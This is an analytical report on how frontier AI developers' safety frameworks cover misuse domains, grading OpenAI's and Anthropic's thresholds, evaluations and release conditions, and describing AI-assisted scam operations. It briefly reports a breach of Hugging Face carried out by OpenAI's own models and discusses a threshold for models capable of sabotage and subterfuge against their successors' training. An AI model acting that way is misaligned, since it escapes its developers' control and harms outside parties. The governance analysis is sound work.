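# Misuse Domains Thinly Covered by Frontier AI Developers' Catastrophic-Risk Safeguards

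## How catastrophic-risk safeguards work and how to grade them

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most of the large ones publish a safety framework, in which they name the gravest dangers their models could create, explain how they will test for them, and commit to protections if a model is capable enough to create them. The list of dangers is usually short, and most lists include biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Other kinds of misuse, from mass fraud to surveillance, tend to fall under a company's ordinary rules for customers, which work quite differently.

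METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), last revised that December, compares the twelve frameworks that existed by then. All twelve include some protection against misuse of a released model, but only nine include capability thresholds, nine include conditions for stopping a release, and seven commit to testing models at full strength. All except Cohere's list biological weapons or a wider class that contains them.

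The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and the law now covers part of them. As METR notes, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. Some companies address these requirements in separate documents. OpenAI, for example, has issued its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose and keeps its older framework as the foundation for the most serious risks. Anyone checking a developer's coverage may therefore have to read two documents, which may define catastrophe differently.

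### Thresholds and uplift

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, or can help a person do, that would make a severe harm much more likely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) has two levels. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical when it introduces a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Only a few domains have these levels, because OpenAI sets them only for dangers that meet the framework's entry criteria.

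Most misuse thresholds are based on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools available without it. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* quotes a version of this definition from Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, who asked whether language models let novices do better than they could with the internet alone. Measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For its upper biological threshold, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because, if a developer compared each new model with whatever was available a month earlier, every release could show a small uplift, yet the releases could together make an incapable novice dangerous.

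Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer can choose from several kinds of protection. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance research institute GovAI, sorts current practice into five types. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what users do with it, and control who gets access to which abilities. They can also evaluate the model before release to help decide whether to launch it and under what conditions. A common monitoring tool is the blocking classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and stops those in a forbidden class.

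### Safety frameworks and usage policies

A usage policy tells customers what they may not do with a model, and developers enforce it through refusals, monitoring and account bans. The main difference from a safety framework is that a usage policy binds the customer rather than the developer. It applies to every model from its first day, whatever the model's capabilities, and a customer who breaks it can lose their account. A framework's heavier protections apply only once a model reaches a capability threshold, and if they are missing, the developer is supposed to hold the model back.

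Developers say they address other harms outside their catastrophic-risk frameworks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, covers catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI likewise states that its wider safety work addresses many harms below its severity threshold. So even if a company's framework omits a domain, the company may well have a rule against that misuse, a team that investigates violations and a record of bans.

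This is hard to judge from outside because both regimes use the same tools. OpenAI's framework lists bans for breaking the usage policy among the protections that could support a launch in a high-risk domain. Anthropic recommends quick action on Usage Policy violations as one defence against biological misuse. A grader can therefore learn little from seeing a classifier or a ban, and needs to know whether the company has committed to having the protection in place, and working, before it releases the model.

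### Seven questions for grading a domain

Seven questions separate the two situations. Each allows a full mark, a part mark or none.

| Question | Full mark | Part mark |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a written threat model? | It gives the kind of actor, the route to the harm and the likely scale | It names the danger and little else |
| Is there a capability threshold? | It describes a level of ability that triggers action | The developer is still researching one |
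| Is there an evaluation before release? | The developer tests new frontier models for this ability before launch | Tests are occasional, or come after launch |
| Does crossing the threshold require a safeguard? | The developer commits to protections of a named kind | The developer commits to adequate protection and leaves the kind open |
| Does anyone test the safeguard? | People try to defeat it, and the developer measures how they fare | The developer reports routine performance only |
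| Is there a condition on release? | The model stays back until the protections suffice | The developer weighs the danger without a fixed bar |
| Is there monitoring with public reporting? | The developer watches for the misuse and regularly publishes findings | It does one of the two |

Adding up the marks would be a mistake because some questions matter more than others. Thresholds, evaluations and release conditions all apply before anyone outside the company can misuse the model. The required safeguard depends on the threshold, because crossing the threshold is what triggers the requirement. Monitoring and reporting are valuable, but they mostly address misuse that has already started. A developer can have an excellent threat model for a domain and publish frequent reports on it, yet still be free to release any model.

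A grade can be based on a developer's written commitment or on practice that outsiders can observe. It helps to say which, because a developer may stop a practice next year if it hasn't committed to it, and may never have acted on a commitment if outsiders can see no sign of it.

### Biological weapons as the yardstick

Biological weapons are the domain where developers' protections go furthest, and both OpenAI and Anthropic earn at least a part mark on every question.

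| Question | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Full | Full |
| Capability threshold | Full | Full |
| Evaluation before release | Full | Full, on past practice |
| Required safeguard | Part | Full |
| Test of the safeguard | Full | Full |
| Release condition | Full | Part |
| Monitoring and public reporting | Full | Full |

The threat models specify whom a model could help. OpenAI's framework rates a model High if it gives meaningful help to a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The concern is more frequent terrorism by non-state groups. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the gravest class used by the US Centers for Disease Control, or if it can be connected to laboratory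 equipment and complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention. OpenAI puts the possible toll at millions of deaths. It also uses biological tests as the indicator for the whole category, including chemical weapons, because biological threats could be more severe.

Anthropic's lower threshold is almost the same. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The upper threshold concerns new weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19, and the imagined actor is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace a specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of perhaps hundreds worldwide. A threat model this detailed earns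 a full mark and gives evaluators something to test.

OpenAI starts with automated evaluations and decides in advance which scores would be worrying. Staff run them on every covered model before deployment and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to extract harmful help) or work in a physical laboratory. The biological tests cover information needed at five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent, and include practical matters such as troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best available supporting software, and treats the result as a lower bound on what misusers might eventually get from it.

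Anthropic's current policy is less definite on this point. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in highly specific terms, ahead of time, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its grade therefore has to rest on the testing it has done. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to METR, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices, measured how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and used a public benchmark of laboratory biology. Anthropic did that testing under an earlier version of the policy, so a careful grader would look for equivalent tests of each new model.

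Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a named set of protections, including blocking classifiers at least as robust as its first generation and access controls that let trusted users receive exemptions. It tracks jailbreaks, the techniques users employ to get around a model's restrictions, through red-teaming, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find a way through) and threat intelligence. For the upper threshold, Anthropic says it will extend protections at least this strong to a wider set of uses. The exemptions can serve a legitimate purpose, since a vaccine researcher may need answers that a classifier would block. Anthropic decides who qualifies.

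OpenAI requires misuse safeguards that meet a "High standard" before external deployment, but the standard mostly sets out the form of argument the company must make. OpenAI has to show that it has dealt with every plausible known route to severe harm, using one or more of three claims: users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, monitoring will catch them before the harm grows too large, or the people with access will not use the model that way. An appendix gives examples of measures that could support each claim. This flexibility has a benefit, since the best protection in 2027 may not exist yet. But it is much harder for an outsider to check whether OpenAI's argument was good enough than to check whether Anthropic runs a classifier.

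The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the same complaint, calling the directions for misuse safeguards fine but finding it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI does at least require itself to choose a measure for each safeguard and a score it must reach. Its examples include how much effort red-teamers need to succeed, how long the company takes to patch a known jailbreak, and how many accounts a tester can open without detection. In version 2, OpenAI also dropped its earlier method of simply rerunning capability tests on the protected model, which it now calls flawed. A model trained to refuse will do badly on a standard test even if a patient attacker could persuade it to comply. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers have begun exploring ways to turn such tests into estimates of the remaining risk. So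 even in biology, a developer can get a full mark for serious testing without anyone knowing how much risk remains.

OpenAI's release condition is the firmest part of its framework. The company will not release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable protection, provided it says so publicly, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and remains more protective than the rival.

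Commercial pressure could weaken such conditions, but they have evidently constrained OpenAI to some extent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI followed the framework's approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced biological abilities. A more recent cyber case is better documented. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It gave two reasons, a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that designation on 1 September. But version 2 of the framework says OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached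 Critical, and in August the company was still promising to revise it.

Anthropic's release condition is weaker than it used to be. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic has replaced the fixed standard with Risk Reports, in which it explains whether it believes a model's benefits justify its risks. This change lowers its grade even if the argument is right, but it still gets partial credit because its promise to use biological classifiers remains unconditional.

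Both companies report publicly. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to publishing its findings with each frontier release, including findings on safeguards for models beyond High. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions and aims to submit them to outside reviewers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, also brings in four outside groups, including METR, to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. How useful this is for any one misuse domain will depend on whether the assessors examine the safeguards for that domain.

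### Thin coverage, and what a grade leaves out

Coverage of a domain is thin when the developer has set no capability threshold, required evaluation or release condition for it. Protection then depends on the usage policy and on enforcement after the fact. Such coverage can still earn marks for monitoring and reporting, and sometimes for its threat model.

A thinly covered domain can still have some protection. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework places nuclear and radiological threats in a research category without High or Critical levels, so it states no level of nuclear ability at which OpenAI would have to delay a launch. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons, tests those refusals, and plans to consult the US government on how to assess the danger.

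Grades also go out of date quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. METR's comparison uses version 2.2, whose weapons thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The corresponding thresholds in version 3.4 name only chemical and biological weapons. The statement "Anthropic covers nuclear weapons" could therefore be correct for one version and wrong for another, so a grade is nearly useless without a version and a date.

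The larger limitation is that the seven questions measure written commitments and visible practice, not money or staff, which developers rarely publish by domain. A company could have forty investigators working on fraud and two on biology without its framework showing it. The few public figures give little information about how resources are divided. Hindustan Times reports commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic to a British AI Biosecurity Lab, but the lab is also meant to speed up research on medicines and vaccines, so the sum is not a budget for safeguards. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of training and evaluation runs adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. That monitoring covers the models' own behaviour inside the company, and OpenAI gives no comparable figure for fraud, influence operations or any other misuse by customers.

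## Reading the rules that admit a danger to a framework

A developer sets a capability threshold, a required test and a release condition for a domain only if it decides the domain belongs in its framework. The entry rule is the condition a domain must meet to be included. A reader who knows the rule can often work out why a danger is missing and whether the stated reason for leaving it out applies.

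OpenAI publishes its rule as five criteria, which date from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (15 April 2025). It announced a rewrite in August 2026 but had apparently not released it by the end of November, so the five criteria still apply. Anthropic uses a looser idea of catastrophe, and the new laws on frontier AI set different thresholds from either company's.

### OpenAI's five criteria

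OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into Tracked Categories, which have High and Critical thresholds, and Research Categories, which have neither. It tracks a capability if the risk meets all five of these conditions, which it based partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework:

- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal route from frontier AI to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
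- Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area would reach OpenAI's bar for severe harm, with casualties in the thousands or losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome as described (at that scale, for that cost, or with that kind of actor) using existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

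OpenAI's plausibility criterion is easy to satisfy. It requires a route to harm but sets no minimum probability, so it mainly excludes dangers for which nobody can describe such a route.

The severity criterion excludes far more dangers. An attack that killed 300 people or cost $5 billion would fall short. OpenAI says it set the bar this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. But the definition doesn't require the deaths or losses to come from a single incident. On a literal reading, a million separate crimes that together cost $300 billion would reach the economic threshold. If OpenAI excludes such aggregate harm, it is probably because of another criterion.

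The most likely candidate is the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Losses that build up over years give banks, police and legislators time to react, and a developer can argue that they will. A slow harm still qualifies if nothing can stop it. A pandemic, for example, may take months to reach its full toll, so it qualifies as irremediable rather than instantaneous. Judging whether a remedy is feasible depends more on institutions than on models, and OpenAI doesn't explain how to make that judgement.

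Whether a danger is measurable depends on the state of testing as well as on the danger itself. A capability can threaten thousands of lives and still fail this criterion because the outcome depends on things a test cannot reproduce, such as how an audience reacts, because the testers lack access to the relevant knowledge, or because nobody has built a test. Research can change the result. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, describes the company's Tracked Categories as established areas with mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards. This description is not a sixth criterion, but it suggests that a domain with good tests is more likely to become a Tracked Category.

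OpenAI's net-new test can admit crimes that people already commit, because the novelty may lie in the scale, the cost or the actor. States have run biological weapons programmes before, but a novice working with a chatbot would be a new kind of actor. Likewise, the High threshold for cybersecurity covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, and OpenAI describes the resulting danger partly as a greater volume of existing cyberattacks. Much therefore depends on how the developer describes the outcome. Theft is an old crime, for example, but it might count as net new if described as "theft from a million people by one person in a week".

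OpenAI applies the criteria through what it calls a holistic risk assessment, drawing on its own research and, where appropriate, on outside experts, industry bodies and the US government. The Safety Advisory Group then approves the threat models for tracked categories. Version 2 gives short explanations only for the categories that changed. It doesn't show how each danger fared on each criterion, so outsiders have to work out the rest themselves.

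One of those explanations suggests that OpenAI can be flexible about severity. It made AI self-improvement a tracked category because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities would be plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, with "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". The severe harm would come indirectly, as faster research produced new dangers more quickly than the company's oversight could handle. OpenAI names no particular event that would kill thousands of people. Tracking self-improvement may well be the right decision, but a developer that accepts an indirect route to harm there can't reject another domain merely because its route is indirect.

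### Biological weapons pass, and chemical weapons come with them

Biological weapons meet every criterion fairly easily. OpenAI has a detailed account of how they could cause harm, tests for each stage of that process, and an estimated toll far above the severity threshold. A novice who could make a known agent would be a new kind of attacker, and OpenAI notes that society has few safeguards against the worst agents once they spread. The fit is so close that it can be hard to tell whether the criteria were written neutrally or partly with biological weapons in mind.

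It is less clear that chemical weapons would qualify on their own. A chemical attack is instantaneous, but poison doesn't spread from one victim to the next, so an attacker would need a large quantity or an unusually crowded place to harm thousands. OpenAI didn't have to settle the question, because it put chemical weapons in the same category as biological ones. A capability area meets the severity criterion if it contains at least one sufficiently bad threat model, and this one contains biological attacks.

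The grouping gives chemical weapons a threshold but weakens their testing, because OpenAI ranks chemical evaluations below biological ones and uses the biological results for both. That works as long as a model's chemical and biological abilities improve together. A model that was strong in chemical synthesis but weak in laboratory biology could look safe on the biological tests and yet help a novice make a nerve agent. OpenAI commits to building safeguards against both threats. Still, on the grading scheme, chemical weapons deserve a full mark for the threshold and perhaps only a part mark for evaluation before release.

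The Critical threshold also leans towards biology. A model can meet it by helping an expert develop a new threat, which could in principle be chemical, or by doing the work itself, which counts only for biological threats.

### Why nuclear and radiological weapons moved to research

In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a research category, even though it expects nuclear risks to be severe. OpenAI says that building a working nuclear weapon takes substantial expertise, much of it classified, so nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers, including access to fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics.

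OpenAI doesn't match these reasons to its criteria, but it's easy to do. Classification makes the risk hard to measure, because a company can't write a good test of weapons knowledge that its staff aren't allowed to see. The physical barriers make the risk less plausible, because better advice from a model doesn't supply enriched uranium. The harm would clearly be severe and irreversible. It would also be net new if a group got a nuclear weapon that it couldn't have built before.

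This exclusion is reasoned, and the physical barriers are a good argument for it. But governments often classify knowledge because it is dangerous, so a rule that admits only what a company can measure may exclude a danger for the same reason that governments guard it. Governments could help by running tests on a developer's behalf. OpenAI has that kind of cooperation in mind, since it plans to respond to nuclear capability by strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government. Its plans are less definite here than for autonomous replication, another research category, which covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI lists promotion to a tracked category as the potential response to autonomous replication, but only stronger safeguards and unspecified further action for nuclear weapons.

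OpenAI gives much less reasoning for moving radiological weapons. These spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so an attacker needs neither fissile material nor a warhead design, and most of OpenAI's explanation doesn't apply to them. The company calls radiological risks related but distinct, says that its nuclear work informs its work on them, and prioritizes nuclear research because the harm could be greater. A radiological attack might rarely meet the severity bar, because contamination and clean-up would probably do more damage than the radiation does to people, but OpenAI doesn't make that argument. It seems to have moved radiological weapons because they share a category with nuclear ones, the reverse of what happened to chemical weapons.

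OpenAI has some obligations for a research category. It commits to developing the threat models, working on better measurements and publishing summaries where feasible. It also sends periodic reviews to the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend changes to the framework. None of these obligations delays a launch. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, more than a year later, OpenAI repeated nearly the same explanation about classified expertise and fissile material, and said it would continue to develop threat models for both kinds of weapon. A category can stay in research indefinitely without OpenAI breaking any promise, so anyone grading this domain should ask what the research has produced.

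### Anthropic's "plain meaning" of catastrophe

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (8 July 2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and does not list conditions that a risk must meet. The phrase refers generally to the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic also says it wants to limit the policy to central measures against the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

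Anthropic's wording is of little use to an outsider as a test. OpenAI's figure of thousands of casualties can at least be debated, but "most severe" has no lower limit and "prioritise most" describes a choice Anthropic has already made. Anthropic's examples also sound graver than some of the dangers it covers. Its lower weapons threshold includes chemical weapons that people with basic technical training could make and deploy, and few such attacks would destabilise global systems. The examples are evidently not meant as a minimum, and they leave Anthropic free to include or omit almost anything short of human extinction without contradicting itself.

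The four thresholds show more clearly what the policy covers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and the other for new ones. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic names chemical weapons alongside biological ones at both levels. In practice, the upper threshold probably applies mostly to biological weapons, because it uses COVID-19 as a comparison.

Another threshold, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. A model reaches this threshold when people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and when it is capable enough of independent action and subterfuge that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. For now, Anthropic expects the threshold to matter mostly inside AI companies, where a model might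 interfere with how its successors are trained or with the evidence about their safety.

The remaining threshold, usually shortened to AI R&D, covers automated research and development in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly upset the global balance of power. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples. But the company currently evaluates only AI research, so weapons development has no test of its own. It argues that AI research suits current models, is easier to assess, and could by itself accelerate progress enough to bring on the other dangers quickly.

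Anthropic defines this threshold far more precisely than it defines catastrophe. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the rate of AI progress doubles, so that two years of normal progress happen in one, and the doubling plausibly owes much to automated research. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each tripled in a normal year, the effective scale of training would grow ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in the same year.

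Once a model reaches that point, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry no longer depend on a list of domains. Anthropic says a developer should show that no user or team, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm through the developer's products or stolen model weights. The same should hold for malicious employees. That would cover a catastrophic attack by any means, including those with no threshold today. But Anthropic doesn't bind itself to these recommendations. The measures it plans to take regardless mostly concern security and monitoring inside the company, though they also include making its internal red-teaming better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounty programmes.

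Anthropic's rule for admitting a danger is set out in its Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. Its policy requires each report to give the criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks Anthropic assesses, and to include at least the threat models behind the policy's four thresholds, so the policy's list is a minimum. That list can also change between reports. Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3 of the policy, on 26 May 2026, and the introduction to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers that update and one for automated AI research.

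### Developers and domains

The table shows what each document covers, including OpenAI's separate framework for legal requirements. "None" means the document has no threshold or risk tier for the domain, though the company may still forbid the misuse in its usage policy.

| Domain | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
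|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers | Two thresholds |
| Chemical weapons | Same thresholds, with biological tests as the indicator | Same tiers, with biological tests first | Same two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Named as a risk, but no tier of their own | None |
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers | None |
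| Automated AI research | High and Critical thresholds | Part of loss of control | One threshold |
| Misaligned or uncontrolled models | Research categories | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | One threshold |
| Influence operations | None | Named as a risk, approach still exploratory | None |
| Large-scale fraud | None | None | None |
| Conventional weapons | None | None | None, though automated weapons development is named |
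| Surveillance | None | None | None |

The two companies agree fully only on biological and chemical weapons, for which both have thresholds, and on fraud, conventional weapons and surveillance, for which neither does. For other developers, METR's comparison is a reasonable starting point, but where it differs from a developer's own current document, the developer's document should take precedence.

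### What the law adds

Legal lists are only a partly independent check on the companies' choices. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that developers' frameworks served as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If a company and a legislature both leave out surveillance, for instance, the legislature may have started from the company's list.

Even so, the law goes further in several places, and the clearest evidence is in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI names California's law and the EU's code of practice there, but not New York's act. It defines systemic risk to include a model materially contributing to more than 50 fatalities, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. This is far below the severity threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

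The law's dollar threshold is lower than the one in OpenAI's voluntary framework, but a single incident has to meet it. Damage of $300 billion spread over a million crimes could meet OpenAI's threshold and still fall short of the law's, because no individual crime comes near $1 billion. So the law is stricter about medium-sized disasters but more lenient about aggregate harm, which readers will miss if they compare only the dollar figures.

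The EU code names four systemic risks, and OpenAI organises its legal framework around the same four:

- Cyber offence, including large-scale attacks on critical systems.
- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Harmful manipulation, which OpenAI takes to include influence operations and election interference.
- Loss of control over a model.

Manipulation is the clearest addition, because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework in 2025. Nuclear and radiological weapons also become part of a named risk. But naming a risk doesn't guarantee much. OpenAI's tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons describe help with biological and chemical threats but set no level of nuclear ability that would trigger stronger protection. Its approach to manipulation is still exploratory, and the company prefers monitoring models after release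 to testing them beforehand.

The lower harm figures have also had little visible effect on OpenAI's capability levels. The second and third tiers for weapons repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the voluntary Preparedness Framework almost word for word, and the upper cyber tiers closely follow their counterparts there. OpenAI now recognises a risk at 50 deaths, but it still places models in higher tiers based on the abilities it chose when the threshold was thousands. A grader should check the tiers as well as the definition of harm.

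A danger must also fit one of a framework's categories. A bombing that killed 60 people with a model's help would exceed the death threshold in OpenAI's definition, but explosives don't fall under any of its four categories unless the case also involves, for example, a cyberattack or a model acting alone. Lowering the harm threshold wouldn't cover a domain that has no category.

Another clause in California's law, on crimes that a model commits without human oversight, could bring in new kinds of crime. OpenAI reflects it in its loss-of-control category, which includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This adds ordinary crimes to a list that otherwise consists mostly of exotic weapons. But the clause is aimed at a model acting on its own, so it doesn't clearly cover misuse in the usual sense, such as a criminal directing a model through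 each step of an extortion scheme.

The law also requires OpenAI to determine whether a safety incident is reportable and, if so, to inform the authorities by the legal deadline. In other respects the voluntary framework is stricter. It doesn't depend on how much computing power was used in training, whereas the legal definitions do, and it can halt a model's development as well as its release.

Anthropic separates the two regimes more sharply, saying it will use separate compliance documents to meet legal requirements that exceed or differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a risk is missing from that policy, a grader should therefore conclude only that Anthropic has set no threshold for it under its own framework, not that the company ignores the risk or is breaking the law.

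### The rewrite that OpenAI has announced

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dates to December 2023. That date is a little misleading for the entry rule, since the five criteria first appeared in April 2025.

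OpenAI described an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", but gave no date or new criteria. The changes it described were about monitoring its models during training, keeping them isolated from the internet and getting better evidence that they behave as intended. These changes respond to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI's own models carried out, and to Astra's cyber abilities. Nothing in the announcement suggested that OpenAI was reconsidering fraud, conventional weapons or surveillance.

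Later documents suggest the same. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), OpenAI said it was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risk a system poses. It didn't say whether this framework would be part of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) organises protection by layer and by stage of a model's life, from research to external release. This approach can make a model safer in every domain at once, but it doesn't specify which kinds of misuse the company must test for.

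Meanwhile, OpenAI still uses the existing levels. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, compared with High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. When the new framework appears, its entry rule will deserve a closer look than its list of domains, because a small change in the rule's wording could greatly change which harms the framework covers. For example, if OpenAI dropped the condition that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, it would lose what is probably its best textual reason for excluding aggregate harm.

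## Large-scale fraud

Fraud is the clearest case of aggregate harm. Nearly all of the damage comes from thefts too small to count as catastrophes, yet the yearly total is tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, depending on the estimate. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has set a capability threshold for fraud. Judging that choice requires knowing how AI changes scams and how much of the loss AI causes.

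### How a scam operation works

Large scams tend to run in three stages. Scammers contact huge numbers of strangers through text messages, dating profiles or advertisements, spend days or months winning over the few who answer, and then find reasons for them to pay. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) calls these stages the ping, the zing and the sting.

Most of the labour goes into first contact and trust-building. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them survivors of human trafficking. The study focused on romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds an intimate relationship with the victim and then steers them towards a fake investment platform. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff handled first contact and trust-building. The other 13% were managers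 and specialists, who took over once a worker had won the victim's trust and also ran the technology and the money laundering. Gressel and colleagues treat the 87% as the share of scam labour that a language model could readily take over. That figure comes from a single division, so it is better evidence of how such a company works than of the industry as a whole.

Translation is the simplest way AI models save scam operations labor. Most of the scam-related requests that OpenAI saw in 2025 were for basic tasks of this kind. A worker pastes in a victim's message, reads it in his own language and asks for a reply in the victim's. An operation can then choose victims for their wealth, whatever language they speak, and supervisors can manage workers with whom they share no language.

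A model also removes the limit on how many conversations one person can keep going. Workers in the compounds already manage dozens at a time, but they have to remember the details of each invented lover, such as their job. A model can keep these personas consistent and invent new ones with almost no effort. One operation that OpenAI banned in 2025 ran a WhatsApp group that would have looked to a newcomer like a lively group of traders. The operation filled it with about half a dozen fake investors and an "expert", then translated their entire conversation from Chinese in one block.

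A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT for ordinary office work: organising schedules, assigning desks and dormitory places, and managing its accounts.

AI barely changes scammers' other costs. One of the insiders said that a replica of a trading website with its source code cost little more than $200, so AI couldn't save much there. Scammers still need advertisements or accounts to reach people and a way to receive and launder the money. Banks, social networks and phone companies control most of those steps, which is one reason the AI model may not be the best place to stop a scam.

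### What the published cases establish

A developer can see what scammers type into its models and what the models produce, but it usually can't see bank transfers. Its reports are therefore good evidence of scammers' methods but poor evidence of how much they steal.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. Its paid social media advertisements for a fake dating and escort service led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation then moved to Telegram, where the men received both automated messages and messages from human workers using ChatGPT. A supposed mentor pressed each man to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "tasks", such as supporting a chosen woman in a competition. The scammers then invented one last large fee and blocked him. They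 used ChatGPT to write daily reports that listed each victim and estimated how large his final payment could be.

OpenAI observed the advertisements, forged letters and staff reports directly, but the scale of the fraud is much less certain. The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI says it could not verify. Its estimate that the network was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month" presumably rests on the same messages. OpenAI also converts one letter's demand for 20.5 million rupiah to $12,000, but at about 17,000 rupiah to the dollar the sum is closer to $1,200.

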